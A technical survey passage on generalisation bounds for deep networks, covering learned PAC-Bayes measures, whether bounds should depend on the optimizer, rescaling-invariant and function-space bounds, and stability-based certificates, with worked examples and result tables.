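Another approach is to train a second network to predict the gap. Viallard, Emonet and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging PAC-Bayes Theory and Gibbs Distributions for Generalization Bounds with Complexity Measures*, prove a bound that accepts any measure μ, including a learned one. It applies to a network h drawn at random with probability proportional to e^(−μ(h)), so networks with a low μ are more likely. If h′ is another network, drawn uniformly from a bounded set without looking at the data, then with probability at least 1 − δ

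kl( r(h) ‖ R(h) ) ≤ ( μ(h′) − μ(h) + ln(8√n/δ²) ) / n

The bound is tight when the measure is not much higher for the random network h′ than for h. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, the norms tested, including the path norm and the distance from initialisation, gave vacuous bounds. The learned measure gave tight bounds without using part of the data to choose the prior.

This is weaker evidence for the learned measure than it seems. A measure that gave every network the same value would make μ(h′) − μ(h) zero and the right-hand side as small as possible, but it could not rank the networks. The theorem also requires h to be drawn exactly from the stated distribution, whereas in the experiments Viallard and colleagues approximated the draw with ten epochs of noisy gradient steps, starting from a network already trained with SGD. The low test errors may therefore be due more to that starting network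 than to the measure.

Viallard and colleagues also criticise the two large ranking studies. They conclude from the rescaling problem that a norm cannot be a good proxy for the generalisation gap, however well the two correlate across trained networks. The rescaling problem does show that a norm cannot fully explain the gap, but a norm could still be a useful predictor for networks trained in similar ways. Their own learned measure takes raw weights as input, so rescaling could distort it too.

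### Tight bounds can also rank networks wrongly

Compression bounds are much tighter than norm-based ones, but the 2026 results for safety judges and Amazon-review classifiers show that they can also rank networks in the wrong order. Networks with similar true errors are hard to rank because the slack, which is the gap between a bound and the true error, can vary by more than the errors do. If two networks have true errors of 5% and 6%, and each bound is zero to ten percentage points above the true error, the better network can easily have the higher bound. To guarantee the right order, the slack in the two bounds must differ by less than one point.

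## Should a bound depend on the optimizer, and can the dependence be removed?

A bound should depend on the optimizer to the extent that the optimizer affects how well the network generalises. The dispute is about cases where a bound's value changes while the test error stays the same. Researchers have tried to remove such changes by making bounds insensitive to rescaling, by bounding functions instead of weights, and by including the training path in the bound. The first two approaches remove some or all of the dependence, but neither keeps only the part that reflects generalisation. Including the training path keeps the dependence, but there is little evidence so far from deep networks to support this approach.

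### The case for dependence

*Generalization bounds for deep learning* (Valle-Pérez and Louis, 2020) lists seven requirements for a good theory of generalisation. One is that the predicted error should capture differences in generalisation between optimizers.

Such differences can be large. Ashia Wilson and colleagues constructed an extreme case in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (2017). Labels are +1 or −1, with +1 more common. The first feature of every input equals its label, and the next two always equal 1. Each training example also has private features, which are 1 for that example and 0 for all other inputs. Examples labelled +1 have one private feature, and those labelled −1 have five.

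Starting from zero weights, Adam gives the first three features equal positive weights. It gives each private feature a weight of the same size, with the sign of its example's label. If that size is 1, the training scores are 4 and −4, so the model fits every label. A new input has none of the private features seen in training, so its score is its label plus 2. This score is positive for both classes, so the model misclassifies every new input labelled −1.

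Gradient descent on the squared error finds the smallest weight vector that fits the labels. This vector relies mostly on the first feature. With 60 training examples labelled +1 and 40 labelled −1, new inputs score about 0.99 if their true label is +1 and about −0.94 if it is −1, so the model classifies them all correctly.

If 40% of new inputs have the label −1, Adam's error is 40% and gradient descent's is zero, although both fit the training data. A bound that gave both models the same value would have to be at least 40% to be valid for Adam, so it would be loose by at least 40 percentage points for gradient descent.

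Wilson and colleagues also reported that SGD often generalised better than adaptive methods on real deep-learning tasks. Later evidence doesn't support a fixed ranking. Among the 2,187 networks that Jiang and colleagues trained in 2019, no optimizer was consistently better. In the 2026 simulations by Braun and colleagues, whether gradient descent or spectral descent generalised better depended on the structure of the data. A good bound therefore can't just add a penalty for using Adam or Muon.

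### Equal accuracy and equal predictions

Zhang and Louis accept that the optimizer can change the learned function and that a measure should detect this. They object to measures that change drastically while test error and predictions stay essentially the same. They describe two ways to make a fair comparison: comparing networks at matched points in training, such as the first epoch with 100% training accuracy, and rescaling the weights without changing the function.

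Only the second guarantees equal predictions. Two networks that fit every training label can still classify new images differently, even if they make the same number of errors. The audit's spread score pairs runs by test error and does not measure whether their predictions agree.

Equal accuracy is good evidence that two networks make similar predictions only when their error rates are low. Wherever two classifiers disagree, at least one is wrong, so the share of inputs on which they disagree is at most the sum of their error rates. The two ResNet-50 networks on MNIST, with errors of 1.6% and 2.2%, can therefore disagree on at most 3.8% of images, yet their path norms differ 17,000-fold. Two networks with 30% error could disagree on as many as 60% of inputs.

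A valid bound may also differ between two functions with the same risk. For example, a PAC-Bayes bound will be lower for the function the prior gave more weight. This is a problem if the bound is meant to explain generalisation, but not if it is only meant to certify the risk. If the bound changes while the function stays the same, no property of the function can explain the change.

The experiment with a growing learning rate is therefore the best evidence that part of the dependence is a defect. The ordinary comparisons between optimizers are less conclusive, particularly on harder datasets. A direct check would count how often the SGD and Adam networks disagree on new images, which requires no labels, and compare this with how often two SGD networks with different random seeds disagree. If the two rates were similar but the measure changed much more between optimizers than between seeds,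 different predictions could hardly explain the change.

### Making the bound invariant to rescaling

Zhang and Louis report that some measures in their tests still changed qualitatively, even when adjusted for the margin, the initial weights or the size of each weight. This is their response to the objection that the fragility found in the audit comes from crude measures, and that normalised versions already solve much of the problem. A more systematic approach is to build the symmetry of ReLU networks into the bound.

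Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, do this for PAC-Bayes. They start from a Gaussian posterior around the trained weights, then rescale each hidden unit by some factor in every noisy network drawn from it. This leaves each network's function unchanged, and therefore also the average risk and training error. The rescaling does change the KL divergence from the prior, so one can look for the factors that minimise it.

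Choosing the factors after training requires no extra penalty, because the PAC-Bayes theorem holds for all posteriors at once. Rescaling the prior as well would not help, because the divergence depends only on the relative scale of the prior and posterior.

If a unit has as many incoming as outgoing weights, the best factor for its incoming weights is

λ = (b/a)^(1/4)

Here a is the sum of the average squared values of the incoming weights, including their noise, and b is the same sum for the outgoing weights. The rescaling makes a and b equal. Units with different numbers of incoming and outgoing connections need a small correction, which also has an exact formula. Changing one unit affects the best factors for its neighbours, so the algorithm cycles through the units. Rouchouse and colleagues prove that it converges to the unique best solution when the prior is a Gaussian centred at zero.

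In the small network from earlier, rescaling the first hidden unit by a factor of 10 raised the KL divergence from 3,200 to about 100,400. For that unit, a is about 500 and b about 0.09, so the best factor is about 0.117. Rescaling by that factor lowers the divergence to about 3,120. The same procedure on the original network gives about 3,080.

The two results are not quite equal because the two posteriors contain different functions. Adding equal noise to all the weights disturbs the rescaled network's predictions more than the original's, and rescaling the posterior afterwards does not undo this. On the input (1, 1), the output still has a standard deviation of 1.5, compared with 0.27 for the original network. Removing this dependence too would require balancing the trained weights before adding the noise.

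#### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Rouchouse and colleagues tested the method on fully connected networks for MNIST, with 25,000 to 1.5 million weights, and on a convolutional network for CIFAR-10, with 5.2 million weights and 86% test accuracy. The optimised KL divergence was typically about a quarter of the original, which roughly halved the bounds and brought some of them from above 100% to below it.

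Part of the improvement on MNIST probably does not come from the symmetry. The prior's noise had a standard deviation of 1 and the posterior's 0.03, and this mismatch alone adds about 3.0 to the KL divergence for each weight. For the smallest network, this totals about 75,000, enough for a complexity term of 0.83 with 55,000 training images. A unit in the first hidden layer has 784 incoming weights and, in the smaller networks, far fewer outgoing ones. Scaling up the incoming weights also scales up their noise, so the noise on most of the unit's weights moves closer to the prior's. Choosing a better prior width could have achieved some of the same reduction without rescaling.

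All the networks in these experiments were trained with SGD, so the results do not show how much of the difference between optimizers the method would remove. It cannot remove differences that arise because the optimizers find different functions. It also does not handle the separate symmetry of normalisation layers, although merging batch normalisation into the weights first would.

#### Using paths instead of weights

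A stronger version describes each network by the products of the weights along all its paths, together with the sign of every weight. Rescaling a hidden unit leaves this description unchanged. Because the description contains less detail than the weights themselves, the KL divergence between two distributions over networks cannot be larger when computed from the descriptions than when computed from the weights.

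This divergence is also never larger than the smallest divergence that rescaling can achieve. But Rouchouse and colleagues could not compute it for practical networks, because a product of Gaussian weights is not Gaussian and paths that share a weight are not independent. Their rescaling algorithm gives an upper limit on it.

### Bounding functions instead of weights

A bound can go further and depend on the weights only through the function they compute. Valle-Pérez and Louis define a prior over functions by drawing a network's weights at random and recording the resulting function. Many settings of the weights give the same function, so a function's prior probability is the total probability of all the settings that produce it.

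The marginal likelihood, P(S), is the probability that a function drawn from this prior gives the correct label to every example in the training set S. The posterior keeps only the functions that do, in their original proportions. For two-class problems in which some function fits the data perfectly, a function h drawn from this posterior satisfies

−ln(1 − R(h)) < ( ln(1/P(S)) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ) ) / (n − 1)

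The chance of drawing an unlucky training set is at most δ. For any other training set, the chance of drawing a function that violates the limit is at most γ.

The formula is closely related to the small-kl bound. The posterior multiplies the probability of each function it keeps by 1/P(S), so its KL divergence from the prior is ln(1/P(S)). The training error is zero, and kl(0‖R) equals −ln(1 − R). The main addition is the term ln(1/γ), which lets the bound cover a single draw instead of the average over the posterior.

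Suppose there are 10,000 training examples, ln(1/P(S)) is 1,500 and both failure probabilities are 0.05. The other three terms in the numerator are 9.2, 3.0 and 3.0, so the right-hand side is 1,515.2/9,999 ≈ 0.152. The error is therefore below 1 − e^(−0.152), or about 14.1%.

The bound also gives a sensible result for random labels. If random weights produced every labelling of the 10,000 examples equally often, P(S) would be 2^(−10,000) and its negative natural logarithm about 6,931. The bound on the error would then be 50.1%, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

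#### Why the bound follows the learning curve

If we reveal the training labels one at a time, P(S) is the product of the probabilities of predicting each label correctly from the earlier ones. When errors are rare, ln(1/P(S)) is close to the sum of the error rates at every training-set size up to n, so ln(1/P(S))/n is roughly the average of those error rates.

If the error falls as n^(−α), with α between 0 and 1, this average approaches 1/(1 − α) times the current error. With α = 0.5, an error of 10% would give a bound of about 20%. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove that, under these power laws, the bound stays within a constant factor of the expected error if the probability of a wrong prediction stays below some fixed value less than 1. The factor 1/(1 − α) also requires that this probability does not vary too much.

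They tested the bound on 19 architectures and five image datasets, in more than 1,000 experiments. It gave informative limits and followed the differences between datasets, architectures and training-set sizes well. Zhang and Louis also computed the bound in their experiment with scrambled MNIST pixels:

| Network | Pixels | Test error | Marginal-likelihood bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Original | about 3% | 14.2% |
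| Fully connected | Same permutation for training and test | about 3% | 14.2% |
| Fully connected | Independent permutations | 49–50% | 53.2% |
| ResNet-50 | Original | 1.4–2.5% | 10.1% |
| ResNet-50 | Same permutation for training and test | 4.1–6.0% | 17.0% |
| ResNet-50 | Independent permutations | 44–46% | 50.4% |

Applying the same pixel permutation to every image makes no difference to a fully connected network, which has no built-in notion of neighbouring pixels, and the bound stays the same. A convolutional network relies on neighbouring pixels, so its error and the bound both rise.

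#### What the Gaussian process leaves out

The formula contains no trained weights, so it gives the same value for SGD and Adam. This removes the fragility but also prevents the bound from distinguishing the two models in Wilson and colleagues' example. Valle-Pérez and Louis acknowledge that differences between optimizers are beyond the scope of their bound. Zhang and Louis treat the insensitivity as a virtue in a predictor but also call it a limitation.

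A further limitation comes from how the researchers estimate P(S). Drawing random networks until one fits 10,000 labels would take far too long, so they use a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. The outputs of randomly initialised networks approach such a distribution as the layers become infinitely wide. The architecture determines how strongly the outputs for different inputs are correlated, and the researchers estimate P(S) from these correlations.

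This approximation leaves out finite-width effects and feature learning, the process by which hidden layers adapt to the data during training. One could object that the result is more informative about the Gaussian process than about the trained network. Zhang and Louis respond that they use it to calibrate other measures, and that the two kinds of model perform similarly on their datasets. If the bound stopped tracking the error where feature learning matters, they would count that as evidence for studying the trained weights.

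*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) urges more caution about the link between the marginal likelihood and generalisation, and argues that the best PAC-Bayes bounds for deep networks have only a limited connection to either. This criticism applies less directly to Valle-Pérez and Louis's bound, which contains the marginal likelihood explicitly, but it counts against using the success of other PAC-Bayes bounds to support theirs.

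#### Bringing the optimizer back in

The theorem covers functions drawn from the posterior, but an optimizer may find some of them more often than their posterior probabilities imply. Valle-Pérez and Louis cite experiments by Mingard and colleagues in which SGD found functions with roughly their posterior probabilities. They also note that the ln(1/γ) term, which is usually negligible, may matter when comparing optimizers.

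Suppose an optimizer is at most K times as likely as the posterior to return any given function. Its chance of returning one that violates the limit is then at most Kγ. Replacing γ with 0.05/K keeps this chance to at most 5% and adds ln K to the formula's numerator. In the worked example, ln K = 10 would raise the limit of 14.1% by less than 0.1 percentage points, and ln K = 1,000 would raise it to 22.2%.

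An optimizer could therefore differ considerably from the posterior without making the bound useless. But we cannot determine K by inspecting a trained network, and estimating it would require knowing how often the optimizer returns particular functions. The correction can also only loosen the bound, so it could not show that an optimizer generalises better than the posterior.

### Putting the training path into the bound

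The remaining approach keeps the optimizer in the bound through algorithmic stability, which measures how much the final predictor changes when one training example is replaced. If a replacement changes the expected loss on any input by at most β, the expected generalisation gap is also at most β. This is because a training example and a fresh example are interchangeable before training. Swapping them turns the loss on a training example into the loss on an unseen one, so the two losses differ by at most β on average.

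Other bounds use the geometry of the path that the weights follow. Leroux, Marcus and Roger (2026), in *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds*, show that most of them have the same general form:

gap ≲ √( ( complexity of the path + dependence of the path on the data + ln(1/δ) ) / n )

The gap here is the largest on the chosen stretch of the path, so the bound covers every network visited there, not just the last.

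#### Measuring the geometry of a path

One measure of complexity uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of straight lines connecting all the visited points. The measure is the sum of the line lengths, each raised to a power α between 0 and 1. For points at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 5 on a line, the lengths are 0.1, 0.1 and 4.8, so the sum is 5 when α = 1. Points that cluster together add little to the sum. Another measure, the positive magnitude, is the effective number of distinct points at a chosen scale, so a tight cluster counts as little more than one point.

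The sum of line lengths grows with the scale of the weights, but it enters the bound through a logarithm. If every distance became 149 times larger, as in the earlier example with a growing learning rate, the logarithm would increase by at most ln 149 ≈ 5, with the other quantities fixed. In the same example, the product of ten spectral norms grew by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹. A bound based on path geometry should therefore be much less sensitive to the scale of the weights than one based on that product.

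The difficulty is the term for the path's dependence on the data, without which the geometry gives no guarantee. Leroux and colleagues report that researchers can bound this term for some idealised noisy dynamics, but know of no usable bound for SGD or Adam as people use them on deep networks.

Recent work by Tuci and colleagues replaces it with a stability assumption about the whole path. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected worst gap is then at most

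β^(1/3) · ( 4 + 2 · E√(2 ln(1 + K·E_α)) )

where E outside the square root denotes an average over training runs, E_α is the sum over the spanning tree, and K depends on n and on how quickly the loss changes with the weights. The cube root makes this expensive. Suppose β is 1/50,000, which would be very stable for 50,000 examples, and the logarithm is 20. Ignoring a rounding condition in the theorem, the limit is 0.027 × 16.6 ≈ 0.45. If β were 1/1,000, it would be about 1.7, which is vacuous.

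According to the survey, stability is the only known way to obtain such bounds when one cannot control the dependence on the data, as with Adam. The bound then requires a proof that the optimizer is stable enough, and another optimizer may need a different proof.

#### A stability certificate for three optimizers

Katende (2026), in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, proposes a way to compute stability during training. Imagine two runs with the same random choices, whose datasets differ in one example. At each step, the existing difference between the runs grows or shrinks by a factor of at most a_t, and the differing example adds at most b_t. The certificate starts at zero and follows

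C_{t+1} = a_t·C_t + b_t

Small changes in a_t can change the certificate greatly. With b_t = 0.0001 at each of 200 steps, the certificate ends at 0.001 if a_t is 0.9, at 0.02 if it is 1 and at about 35 if it is 1.05. The expected generalisation gap is at most the certificate multiplied by a constant that depends on the loss.

Katende tested it on artificial linear regression problems with 256 training examples and 512 weights, averaging over five random seeds:

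| Optimizer | Certificate | Test error (mean squared) | Test error minus training error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.000093 | 0.060 | −0.004 |
| Full-batch gradient descent | 0.022 | 0.060 | −0.004 |
| Adam | 28.3 | 0.220 | 0.220 |

The certificate is about 1,260 times larger for Adam than for full-batch gradient descent, and Adam's test error is also much higher. Defenders of optimizer-sensitive bounds want this kind of dependence. But the certificate also differs by a factor of about 240 between SGD and full-batch gradient descent, whose test errors agree to four decimal places, so it would count as fragile by the audit's standard.

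A more basic problem with the comparison is that Adam fitted the noisy training labels, with a training error close to zero, while the other two methods did not. Their training errors were about 0.064, slightly above their test errors. Full-batch gradient descent also reached the same test error when Katende randomly permuted the training labels, which suggests that it had learned almost nothing from them. The certificate may therefore reflect how closely each model fitted the training data more than a difference between the optimizers. Katende did not tune Adam's step size, and cautions against concluding that Adam is worse in general.

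The theory describes stability in terms of predictions, but these experiments compute the certificate from distances between weights. In a deep network, that would bring back the rescaling problem. A more informative test would train networks with SGD and Adam to the same training loss, measure how much their predictions change when one training example is replaced, and check whether differences in this sensitivity match differences in test error.

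Even a perfect measure of stability would not explain every case of low risk. Katende proves that some models fit noisy training data exactly and have low risk even though their certificates cannot be small. Replacing one training example can substantially change such a model's predictions on a few unusual inputs while hardly affecting its average error.
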